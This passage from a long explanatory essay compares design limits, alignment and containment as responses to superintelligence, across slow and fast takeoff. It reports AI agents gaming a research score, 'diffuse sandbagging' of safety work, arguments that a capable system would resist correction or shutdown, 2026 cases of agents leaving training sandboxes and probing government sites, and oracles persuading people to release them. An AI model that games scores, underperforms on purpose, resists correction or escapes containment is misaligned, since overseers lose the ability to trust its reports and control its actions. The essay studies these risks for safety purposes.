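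If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 80% when trained on correct answers but 75% when trained on the weak model's answers, the strong model has recovered three-quarters of the gap. Two human researchers spent seven days on the most promising known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, each from a different starting direction, and shared their findings. After five more days, or about 800 hours of combined work, they had recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

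The best method also worked on new tasks, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming. But when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the method produced no statistically significant improvement. The agents may have found methods that suited the small models they were experimenting on. Some agents also tried to game the score. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the weaker teacher.

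Anthropic had chosen a problem that could be scored automatically, so the agents could try an idea, see its score and try again. This probably explains much of the success. Much of alignment can't be scored this way. For example, nobody can calculate whether an argument about a future system's motives is sound. Apparent-success-seeking is most dangerous where a convincing argument earns the same reward as a correct one.

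A model with bad aims could also do safety research slightly worse than it can, in many places at once. Anthropic's *Risk Report* calls this "diffuse sandbagging" and concludes that the company would probably prevent catastrophic harm from it. People can check an individual experiment by repeating it, but a subtle bias in which experiments an AI proposes is harder to notice. Automated safety research therefore needs a model that is already somewhat aligned. The research could then improve alignment further, if people can check enough of the early work.

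### How hard is alignment?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI hold that superintelligence can't be aligned with anything like present understanding. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, and that nobody knows what aims result. Evolution favoured human ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. Training for good behaviour could likewise produce a system whose aims are only loosely related to good behaviour, and a very capable system would find ways to pursue those aims that its trainers had not foreseen.

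Yudkowsky and Soares consider the alignment problem solvable in principle, but not under these conditions. Engineers usually learn from failures, but the first failure of a superintelligent system might leave nobody to learn from it. Methods developed on systems too weak to take control would have to work the first time they were used on systems strong enough to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a space probe, which nobody can repair after launch.

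Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope dispute the comparison with evolution in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023). Evolution could shape a brain only indirectly, through genes, whereas a developer can read and change every weight in a network, repeat any experiment, and correct unwanted behaviour. These advantages help explain why alignment training works as well as it does. But a developer can change weights without understanding them, and Google could change every number in its model while still teaching it to hide its shortcuts.

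Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, thinks steady progress is more likely than a sudden breakdown. His essay *Alignment is not solved but it increasingly looks solvable* (2026) cites falling rates of misaligned behaviour in automated audits of successive models. His approach requires a model that is about as good as people at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, so that they do not have to align a superintelligence themselves. Such a model is much easier to align, because people can still evaluate much of its work. His optimism depends on the audits measuring what they appear to measure, which METR was unable to confirm.

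Not everyone inside the companies shares this optimism. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he expects competition to make every leading company underinvest in safety, and fears agents with "capabilities we can't effectively constrain" within a couple of years. His objection applies even if Leike is right about the science, because companies may not take the time to solve the problem.

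In *Control Inversion* (2025), Aguirre says that people have meaningful control of a system only if they can understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. He thinks such control is essentially unattainable for superintelligence. He argues that instrumental convergence would give the system reasons to resist correction, and that it would be faster and better at strategy than its overseers. Even perfect alignment would not restore control, for much the same reason that Altman and Brockman give. Competition would also push companies to delegate more decisions to the system and weaken their restraints.

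The argument is strong against a system that resists, but it partly assumes that alignment has failed to remove the resistance. An AI could have a stable disposition to accept shutdown, even when shutdown would stop it from finishing its task. Nobody has shown how to train such a disposition reliably, or that doing so is impossible. Aguirre's point about comprehension holds either way, but it supports limits only for someone who wants people to remain in charge even if the outcome would be good without their direction.

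Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* sets a lower standard: people must avoid an AI takeover and still get the main benefits of superintelligence. The system only has to choose something other than takeover in the situations it will actually face. It doesn't need to have perfect values or be trustworthy with unlimited power. Like the employee who could rob her company, it might have some bad motives as long as other motives outweigh them.

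His later essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) describes a way to meet this standard. Developers would first train a system to follow instructions in situations where disobedience could do little harm. They would then make sure it was not faking, and study how its behaviour carries over from one safe situation to another until they could predict it well. They would rely on it in a dangerous situation only after these steps, and would give it instructions that rule out seizing power.

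The plan does not require anyone to solve ethics or fully understand a model's internal workings. Its weakest step is the check for faking, because a system that fakes would corrupt the evidence for every later step. The experiments of 2026 show that this check is already difficult, because models may recognise tests and their reasoning may omit what matters. They also show developers finding bad behaviour, delaying a release and reducing the rate of cheating. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept these successes and still expect failure, because none involved a system that could have taken control. Carlsmith's answer is to learn as much as possible first from systems that could not take control, which is easier if developers can keep capabilities at that level for a while.

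## Containing a system with no capability limit

A barrier that held would protect people regardless of the system's goals, which would be especially valuable now because developers cannot reliably tell whether alignment training has worked. But a system is useful only if something gets through the barrier, and the more that gets through, the less the barrier protects people.

### Physical and informational containment

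*Physical containment* limits the equipment through which a system can sense and affect the world. A developer can run the system on machines with no network connection and give it no robots to operate. In the extreme case, the machines could sit inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. *Informational containment* limits what passes between the system and its users. Complete isolation would be safest, but *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) points out that it could mean giving up the system's enormous potential benefits.

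The usual compromise is an *oracle*, a contained system that can only answer questions. Even with perfect physical containment, an oracle affects the world because people read its answers and act on them. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) mentions informal experiments in which one person played an oracle and tried to talk another into releasing it, and succeeded surprisingly often. These experiments are weak evidence about AI because both players were human, but they suggest that containment also depends on whether the reader can resist persuasion.

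Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, values release above everything else, and has at least one possible answer that would lead people to release it. Under these assumptions, an ordinary oracle would give that answer to any question. They propose two designs meant to be safe even in this case.

### The counterfactual oracle

The *counterfactual oracle* earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose the developer wants to predict a quantity F, such as a company's profit next year. The oracle gives an answer o, and a random process then decides what happens to it. Perhaps 99 times in 100, the oracle's task ends immediately with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. The other time, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an *erasure*, nobody ever sees it. An automatic system waits for the true value of F and scores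 the answer:

reward = −(F − o)² after an erasure, and 0 otherwise

An answer that persuades people to release the oracle earns it nothing. If they read the answer, the oracle has already received its zero, and if they don't, the answer cannot persuade anyone. The oracle can only improve its score after an erasure, where:

expected reward = −(average F after an erasure − o)² − variance of F after an erasure

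Nobody has read o in this case, so o cannot influence F, and the oracle can change only the first term. Its best answer is the average value F would have if nobody read o.

Events may turn out differently when people read a prediction than when they don't. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies whose investors and customers reacted to its predictions. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted profit. For example, if a company would have made 6 and the network predicted 6, publishing the prediction raised the profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions stayed hidden, but not when they were published.

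An oracle rewarded for accuracy after publication could have predicted 10.5 for the same company and been right, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but it would have been choosing the outcome as well as forecasting it. The counterfactual oracle avoids this but makes some errors. Those errors are welcome when the prediction is a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because somebody acted on them. It also describes a version in which answers are erased only in the oracle's planning model of the world, so its owners don't have to discard real ones.

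The original design works only for questions that an automatic system can score without anyone reading the answer. To ask whether a medical treatment will work, the developer must be prepared to test the treatment even after an erasure. The developer also cannot respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer. The automatic scoring must also be impossible to manipulate.

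The design also depends on the oracle pursuing the reward its developer specified. Training can produce a different aim, as it did in the agent that learned to run to the right instead of fetching the coin. A counterfactual oracle therefore needs a little alignment as well as containment.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, can choose only from a list of answers that its developer considers safe. The length of the list determines how much information an answer carries. An answer from a list of two carries one bit, and each doubling of the list adds another, so an answer from a list of 2ᵏ carries k bits.

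| Bits | Possible answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Yes or no |
| 5 | 32 | One of 32 research projects |
| 10 | 1,024 | One of 1,024 candidate drugs |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | One of about a million candidate drugs |
| About 3,000 | About 10⁹⁰³ | A page of English, at roughly one bit per character |

Suppose exactly one of 1,024 candidate drugs works. A researcher who picks at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it. One bit from the oracle, such as which half of the list contains the drug, raises the chance to 0.2%. Five bits raise it to about 3%, and ten bits identify the drug.

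The same arithmetic limits the harm. Suppose acting on a random answer from the list carries a one-in-a-million risk of disaster. An oracle that always picked the worst answer could multiply that risk by at most the number of answers. With one bit, the risk is at most two in a million. With ten bits it is at most about one in a thousand, and with 20 the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. (A quantilizer that keeps a fraction q of its plans has the same bound, with 1/q in place of the number of answers.) One bit is therefore safe but nearly useless. A page of text could be very useful, but it could also be very dangerous, and nobody could check every possible page beforehand.

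Even a one-bit answer is safe only if people could accept the consequences of either a "yes" or a "no". If operators ask whether a reactor is safe to start, a false "yes" could cause a disaster.

An oracle limited to short answers can still convey a lot over many questions, because twenty yes-or-no answers carry about as much information as one choice from a million. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the oracle to maximize only the reward for its current answer, so that it gains nothing by spreading a dangerous message over several answers. In their example, a developer trusts messages of up to five bits but has a question with 1,024 possible answers. The developer could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the other five, but this is safe only if someone can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. Otherwise, each oracle could supply part of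 a harmful message.

The questions need care too, because people always read this oracle's answers. If it names the share that will rise most next week, investors may buy that share and make the answer true. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not people hear it. The reward can still depend on human judgement. For example, to find the most promising research project on a list, a funder could pay for the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

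### The impossibility proof

A container would not need such a short list if it could examine each action and block only the harmful ones. Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no program can do this perfectly for every possible system. Their proof builds on the *halting problem*, the task of determining whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can solve it in every case. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a second program that stops exactly when the first predicts that it won't, so the prediction would be wrong.

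The proof turns a perfect harm checker into a solution to the halting problem:

1. Suppose a program called Harm exists. Given any program R and input D, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running R on D will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation and afterwards does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm reaches its harmful step only if T stops. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never harms anyone.
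4. Harm must therefore answer "yes" for HaltHarm if T stops on I, and "no" if it doesn't.
5. Anyone could then use Harm to find out whether any program stops on any input. Turing proved this impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

For example, T might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. To judge this one HaltHarm program, the checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture that no such number exists.

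Alfonseca and colleagues apply the result to superintelligence by assuming that such a system could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that perfect containment is impossible and that, at best, people would have to accept a small rate of error.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof concerns a checker that must handle every program, but a developer needs to know about only one. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, gives the example of a program whose behavior is obvious because it prints a single sentence and stops. Researchers have also proved that a whole operating system was correctly implemented. CSER adds that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs as part of its work. That would be a design limit in the sense used here,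 and the proof's central assumption would fail.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply, saying that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a system meant to deal with epidemics or poverty could not be so restricted. CSER answers that such problems are not arbitrary either, but concedes that a complex program can still be unpredictable in practice. For today's large neural networks, that practical difficulty matters more than the theorem. In the proof, harm is an explicit instruction in the program, but a real checker would have to predict how people will respond to what a system writes.

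A container could also block any action it cannot verify as harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues count a system as containable only if some strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act when there is not. Dropping the second requirement makes the problem solvable, since a container that blocks everything is safe. A better container would allow an action only after finding a proof that it was harmless. It would sometimes block harmless actions, including some HaltHarm programs whose first part never stops. The theorem therefore rules out a container that is always safe and never blocks a harmless action. This is another form of the trade-off between safety and usefulness.

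The developer can also verify the container instead of the system inside it. Software that passes on one of 32 answers and nothing else can be short and simple, and a proof that it works would hold no matter how capable the system was. The proof would not cover hardware faults or mistakes by the person reading the answer.

The theorem does not favour alignment either. Under Rice's theorem, a related result, no program can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. "Never acts against its developer's wishes" is such a property. Alfonseca and colleagues note that "displays superintelligence" is another, so no perfect general test could enforce a ceiling on capability either. Developers will have to establish facts about particular systems, whichever strategy they choose.

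### Containment in training and in use

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent left its training sandbox. Constantin reports that the company described the pause as coming "at a real competitive cost".

Training should be one of the easiest places to contain a system. The developer controls the machines, has no customers waiting for an answer, and can stop everything if something goes wrong. OpenAI had also had a recent warning. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), models broke out of a test environment in July, and the company announced new protocols in August. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that training resumed on 1 October with further safeguards and no internet access for the most advanced models. Later that month, METR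 and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

These failures show that a barrier can fail against a system well short of superintelligence, even when the developer has just strengthened that barrier. They don't show how often the barriers worked. OpenAI could also stop, repair the barrier and start again, which might not be possible after a much more capable system escaped. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expects to pause again as other problems emerge.

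In normal use, developers and customers give agents much of the access that a sandbox is meant to deny, such as a web connection and the use of their owners' accounts. An agent that uploads one megabyte sends out eight million bits, compared with the five that Armstrong and O'Rourke's cautious developer would allow. Condon describes agents that found freely available information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online, which nobody had asked them to do. An agent with permission to read and write on the web can do this without breaking through a barrier.

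Containment in normal use therefore consists mostly of permissions that set, for example, which files an agent may change or how much money it may spend. Permissions can limit the damage from an ordinary mistake, but they protect much less against a capable agent with bad aims, because it could do harm through actions that each look legitimate.

### How capable can a contained system be?

Containment can provide substantial protection while the people who maintain a barrier are better at finding its weaknesses than the system it contains, and while the people who read the system's output can judge it. Its reliability therefore depends on the system's skill at computer intrusion and persuasion rather than its general intelligence. For an agent with broad access, a reasonable upper limit for relying on containment is the level of human experts in those two skills. Leading models are already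 strong at cyberattacks, so they may be near or past that limit, and barriers around them work better as a second line of defence than as the only one.

A low-bandwidth oracle could remain safe far above that level if every answer on its list is acceptable and it doesn't plan across questions. But its owner would gain less and less from making it more capable, because even a perfect oracle with 32 answers can only pick the best of 32. The owner would always have an incentive to lengthen the list, and a competitor might not use a list at all. Bostrom's expectation that a superintelligence would eventually get past any barrier is most plausible once people have lengthened the list or dropped it.

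A system can have both a wide channel and a dependable barrier only if its design keeps its relevant abilities from outgrowing the barrier. The design could limit the system's overall capability, or only its capacity for intrusion and persuasion. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) discusses *domain-specific oracles*, which answer questions in only one field, and focuses on mathematics. Such an oracle might be superhuman at finding proofs while knowing almost nothing about people or computer networks. It could write a proof thousands of pages long for a simple, verified program to check, and the mathematician would need to read only the program's one-bit answer on whether the proof is valid. That answer would be far more useful than an oracle's unsupported "yes", because the mathematician would not have to trust the oracle. Few other fields have such a checker.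 People must judge for themselves the work of an agent that writes a company's software or negotiates its contracts, so containing that agent depends much more on limiting what it can do.

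## How slow and fast takeoff change the comparison

The speed of a takeoff depends largely on what happens once AI systems do most AI research. Better systems then speed up the work on their successors, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. Progress accelerates if the speedup outweighs the added difficulty and slows down otherwise.

### A model of takeoff speed

Tom Davidson, Daniel Eth and other researchers weigh the two effects with a model that keeps the stock of chips fixed and considers only software, meaning the algorithms, data and training methods that determine how much a chip can achieve. The key quantity, r, is the number of times output doubles when cumulative research doubles, as described in Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* Cumulative research includes all the effort so far because today's software builds on all of it.

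If r is 2, doubling the cumulative research doubles the efficiency of the software twice. For any r, one doubling of the software multiplies cumulative research by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But if AI does the research, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and the work goes twice as fast. Dividing by 2 gives:

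time for a doubling = time for the previous doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

With a first doubling of four months, this produces very different takeoffs:

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5.4 months | 4.8 years | about 18 years |
| 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 3.6 months | 6 weeks | about 25 months |
| 2 | 2.8 months | 5 days | about 13 months |

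Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. Nobody knows how many doublings separate AI that matches human researchers from superintelligence, so the table shows how much the timing depends on r and is not a forecast. New chips would shorten the 18 years.

The four-month first doubling is also an assumption. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), cites estimates that training efficiency improves three- to sixfold a year, or doubles every 4.6 to 7.6 months. If the first doubling took 7.6 months, ten doublings at r = 2 would take about 25 months. But full automation could make the first doubling much shorter. Leading AI developers now employ thousands, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such company's chips could run the equivalent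 of at least millions of top researchers, once AI reaches that level at today's running costs.

### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues rely mainly on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI and got central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be progressing ten times as fast as it is now after about a year and a half. These estimates are very uncertain, and past returns may not continue.

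Using a single r also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a few strong ones. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, if this were true, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates efficiency (how much research AI does per unit of computation) from capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all). Each has its own r, and progress keeps accelerating only if both are above 1.

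Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. Efficiency was usually the bottleneck, and published estimates of how fast it improves differ by a factor of ten. In the simple formula above, ten doublings would take about a year at the top of the efficiency interval and more than a thousand years at the bottom.

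The same model shows how a ceiling on capability could stop an explosion. Research tasks depend on each other, so those that only people can do hold back the rest. Suppose AI can do a share α of the tasks and AI labour is unlimited. Then:

maximum research speed = speed of people working alone × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. If a ceiling left people half the tasks, research could go at most about six times as fast as people could manage alone, or about 370 times as fast if it left them a tenth. A ceiling therefore has to take effect while people still do a substantial share of the research.

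The main objection to a high r is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. With a fixed stock of chips, a larger AI workforce might spend most of its time waiting to run experiments. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software explosion is impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If small experiments can reveal what will work at full scale, the chip shortage matters much less. Nobody has the data to settle this, and Tadepalli's 49% figure does not account for the objection.

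Training takes time as well. The largest runs can last three months or more, which is hard to reconcile with a doubling every five days. Developers could keep improving one model instead of starting again, but nobody knows how much they could improve it that way.

### Evidence from 2026

Better judgement about which experiments to run would ease a shortage of chips. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured this judgement on eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with 2.3 times less experimental computation (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

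Models were reaching a given result much sooner, but the quality of their final results kept doubling every 14.6 months. The first trend suggests a fast takeoff and the second a slower one, and it is unclear which matters more for progress at the frontier.

OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for each workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. OpenAI believes it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and wants an automated researcher by March 2028. But people still intervened in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. Chan and colleagues cite a more direct measure of autonomy from Anthropic, where the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision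 rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

Most of these figures measure activity, which can grow much faster than progress. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, though newer systems were probably approaching it. Opinion was divided in July 2025, when the Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop on the subject. *When AI Builds AI* (Newman, Khan and colleagues) describes some observers who expected rapid acceleration and others who saw AI research assistants as a mundane extension of existing software. The second view is harder to hold after 2026. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki was worried enough to call for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules on the same weekend that OpenAI published its figures.

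### What each strategy needs at each speed

Suppose a developer wants to spend three months checking each new generation of AI, where a generation is one doubling of software efficiency. At r = 0.7, every review ends before the next generation arrives. At r = 2, only the first doubling lasts long enough for a review. A review that began after the fourth doubling would finish as the tenth ended, when the newest software would be 64 times as efficient as the version being checked.

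This assumes that development continues during the reviews. If it stopped each time, ten reviews would add 30 months. Ten doublings would take about 43 months instead of 13 at r = 2, and about 20 years instead of 18 at r = 0.7. A compulsory stop can therefore turn a fast takeoff into a slow one, which is the idea behind Amodei's proposal to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Alignment and containment slow a takeoff only if developers are willing to wait for them.

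A fast takeoff also puts anyone who stops alone at a greater disadvantage. Suppose a rival follows the same path four months behind. When the leader completes its tenth doubling, its software is about 100 times as efficient as the rival's if r = 2, but only about 4% more efficient if r = 0.7. A company that expects r = 2 therefore has a much stronger reason to break an agreement, and a government that expects it has a much stronger reason to fear that another will.

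| Strategy | Takeoff | Must be ready beforehand | Can be repaired on the way | Fails first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design limit | Slow | A rough ceiling and a way to check it | The measure and the level, as training methods improve | Agreement among competitors |
| Design limit | Fast | A tested ceiling, inspectors on site and authority to stop work | Very little beyond stopping | The decision to stop in time |
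| Alignment | Slow | Training good enough for the present generation | Flaws that tests or minor incidents reveal | Tests that models learn to recognise |
| Alignment | Fast | A method that still works on far stronger systems | Flaws that AI researchers can fix and people can check within weeks | Human checking of AI's work |
| Containment | Slow | Isolated training machines and narrow permissions | Leaks that weaker systems expose | Restraint in granting access |
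| Containment | Fast | Barriers that will hold against the strongest system expected | Minor leaks, if someone notices them | The barriers, as hacking skill outgrows them |

A slow takeoff gives developers a chance to learn from failure, but a company can spend the extra years adding customers and giving its systems more permissions instead of improving its tests. Design limits are the only measure that a slow takeoff makes harder in an important way, because governments and companies must maintain them through elections, new algorithms and years of lost revenue.

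In a fast takeoff, a limit needs to last only until people catch up, but they must impose it almost immediately. Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare in advance, because an explosion would outpace normal policymaking. They suggest developing ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres, and rules on how much capabilities may rise in a given period. A government that began writing such rules at the first doubling could easily finish after the tenth.

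Whether people can repair harm in time also depends on the kind of harm. Chan and colleagues note that in computer security, defenders can use AI to work as fast as attackers. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people must manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. Even a perfectly timed warning might leave too little time for defences that people must manufacture and distribute.

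### Safeguards that fail together

Developers can use several safeguards at once. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, show why this helps with a *fault tree*, a diagram that engineers use to trace how an accident could happen. A catastrophe of the kind they consider requires all six of these conditions:

1. AI that improves itself can become superintelligent.
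2. Somebody builds the first such system.
3. Containment fails.
4. Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from causing a catastrophe.

Preventing any one of these conditions is enough. Barrett and Baum use "containment" broadly, to include limits that keep an AI from starting or continuing to improve itself. Their third condition therefore covers both design limits and barriers, and the fourth covers alignment. They also discuss review boards that could steer or forbid risky projects, and AI systems that stop other AI systems from gaining a decisive advantage.

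Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities, because they consider many of the quantities too uncertain. Suppose, for illustration, that containment and alignment each have a 20% chance of failing. The chance that both fail is 4% if the failures are independent, but 20% if both would fail for the same reason, such as a takeoff too fast for anyone to test anything. A fast takeoff can therefore remove much of the benefit of having several safeguards, even if none of them looks much weaker when judged separately.

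### Luuk's case for barriers

Luuk, who would restrict AI's actions and knowledge before its intelligence, starts from a bound on how much intelligence can speed up discovery. An agent tests hypotheses, of which a share p are productive. With probability β, which stands for its intelligence, it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random:

chance of picking a productive hypothesis = β + (1 − β) × p

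Luuk compares an ordinary agent, with β = 0.1, and a superintelligent one, with β = 0.9. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, the ordinary agent succeeds 19% of the time and the superintelligent agent 91%, so the superintelligent agent is 4.8 times as fast. If one in a thousand is productive, it is 8.9 times as fast. If both agents take equally long over each test, the advantage never exceeds a factor of 9 (0.9/0.1), however rare productive hypotheses are.

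He then simulated a search for 100 possible discoveries, some of which depend on others, in six scenarios.

| Scenario | Time per test | Share of guaranteed dead ends | Knowledge at the start | Steps needing authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 1 | 0% | 70% | 0 |
| Disaster waiting to happen | 1 | 75% | 70% | 0 |
| Digital | 1 | 90% | 10% | 0 |
| Digital with barriers | 1 | 90% | 10% | 10 |
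| Physical | 100 | 90% | 10% | 0 |
| Physical with barriers | 100 | 90% | 10% | 10 |

The superintelligent agent was only 1.8 times as fast as the ordinary one at connecting the dots, because there were few mistakes to avoid. With more dead ends, its advantage rose to 7.5 times in the second scenario, 8.6 in the digital one and 8.9 in the physical one. But slow tests delayed every agent. Even one that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time in the physical scenario, compared with 9.4 in the digital one.

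In the digital scenario, authorisation barriers cut the superintelligent agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8. To illustrate with invented figures, if one agent needs 86 days and the other 10, the second is 8.6 times as fast. Adding 32 days of waiting to both gives 118 and 42 days, and the ratio falls to 2.8. The same wait slows the faster agent proportionally more because it needed less time originally. For people trying to respond, the increase from 10 days to 42 is more useful than the lower ratio, since a system can be dangerous whether or not it is much faster than a rival.

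The result assumes that the barriers hold. In the simulation, an agent that reaches a barrier waits for authorisation. People who fear a fast takeoff expect a superintelligent agent to steal a password, exploit a software flaw or persuade someone to let it through. Luuk accepts that if every complex system has such a flaw and a superintelligence will find it, barriers are ultimately futile and alignment is the only option left. But he argues that the agent would still have to find the flaw, obtain the means to exploit it and act before anyone responded. His simulation cannot show how often an agent would succeed, and some much weaker systems escaped in 2026.

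Luuk's case is strongest in the physical scenario, but that scenario also has limited bearing on the start of a takeoff. AI research is mostly digital, and he concedes that digital trial and error can run quickly and in parallel. Slow laboratories would therefore do little to delay the next AI model, though they might delay a new weapon or a new kind of factory.

Luuk also argues against limiting intelligence. In a fast takeoff, nobody could reduce a running system's intelligence faster than the system increased it, so barriers would have to be in place beforehand. In a slow takeoff, there would be time for barriers to work. This is a good argument against imposing a limit late, but a developer can also set a ceiling beforehand. If the ceiling works, the barriers never have to hold against a superintelligence. The simulations give limits some support, because less intelligent agents took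 substantially longer in every scenario.

He raises the familiar objections about usefulness and competition, and also points out that an AI of modest intelligence can still do great harm if it controls something important. That is a good reason to restrict an AI's permissions however capable it is.

### Overhang and the case for moving early

Some people think limits would make a later takeoff faster, because chips and better methods can accumulate while a ceiling holds and developers can use them all at once when it ends. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware gives 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, companies spend 2.5 times as much on it, and algorithms become three times as efficient. After a two-year ceiling that affected none of these trends, developers would have 14 times as much computing power. Combined with the better algorithms, this would be equivalent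 to 127 times as much computing power as before, or about seven doublings, which a developer could attempt in one training run.

The overhang argument is sound for a ceiling that covers only finished models and ends on a fixed date. Limits on chips and research would make the overhang smaller, though they are more intrusive. Governments could also raise the ceiling one doubling at a time, with a three-month review each time, and use up the overhang over 21 months. But the incentive to cheat would be greatest during this period, because anyone who broke the rules could make several doublings immediately. The danger of an overhang therefore depends on whether governments can enforce the limit until it is fully lifted.

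*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs a broader argument that OpenAI's strategy relied on at the time, though its two writers did not work for the company or fully accept the argument. The first claim is that starting early makes a slow takeoff more likely, because few companies are at the frontier and little spare computing power (an "overhang") has accumulated. The second is that a month during takeoff is more valuable than a month before it, because researchers can study powerful systems directly and use each generation to help align the next. On this view, a developer should use up an overhang even if doing so brings AGI sooner.

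One commenter on the essay guessed that a six-month pause would lose about three months during takeoff. Another thought that a month during takeoff was worth ten beforehand for alignment research. Together, these guesses imply that a pause gains six months of research time and loses the equivalent of thirty. But they apply to a pause before takeoff. By late 2026, AI was doing a growing share of AI research, and a pause would give people more time with the kind of system the essay wanted them to study, so the argument that once favoured moving quickly now gives some support to pausing.

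The idea that early progress would be gradual has partly held up. Researchers learned about cheating, escape and hidden reasoning from systems too weak to take control, and they could not have learned all of it from theory. The essay also assumed that the leading companies would all be Western, which would make coordination easier. That assumption has held up less well, since Chinese developers are now only months behind on some abilities.

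Gradual progress can also be fast. At r = 2 the software improves without any sudden jump, yet its last six doublings take three months in total. As another commenter objected, companies cannot simply choose a slow takeoff, because the speed of takeoff depends mostly on the technology. An early start could use up spare chips, but it would not lower r. If r is well above 1, a developer who wants a slow takeoff will still have to stop at some point.

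### Slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone has to choose between halting AI and controlling a superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products, and adopting those products. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. They reject fast takeoff and consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent.

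In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people will remain in control, and that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI. They favour resilience, which means making society better able to withstand failures, and see no need for drastic limits. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, interventions designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse.

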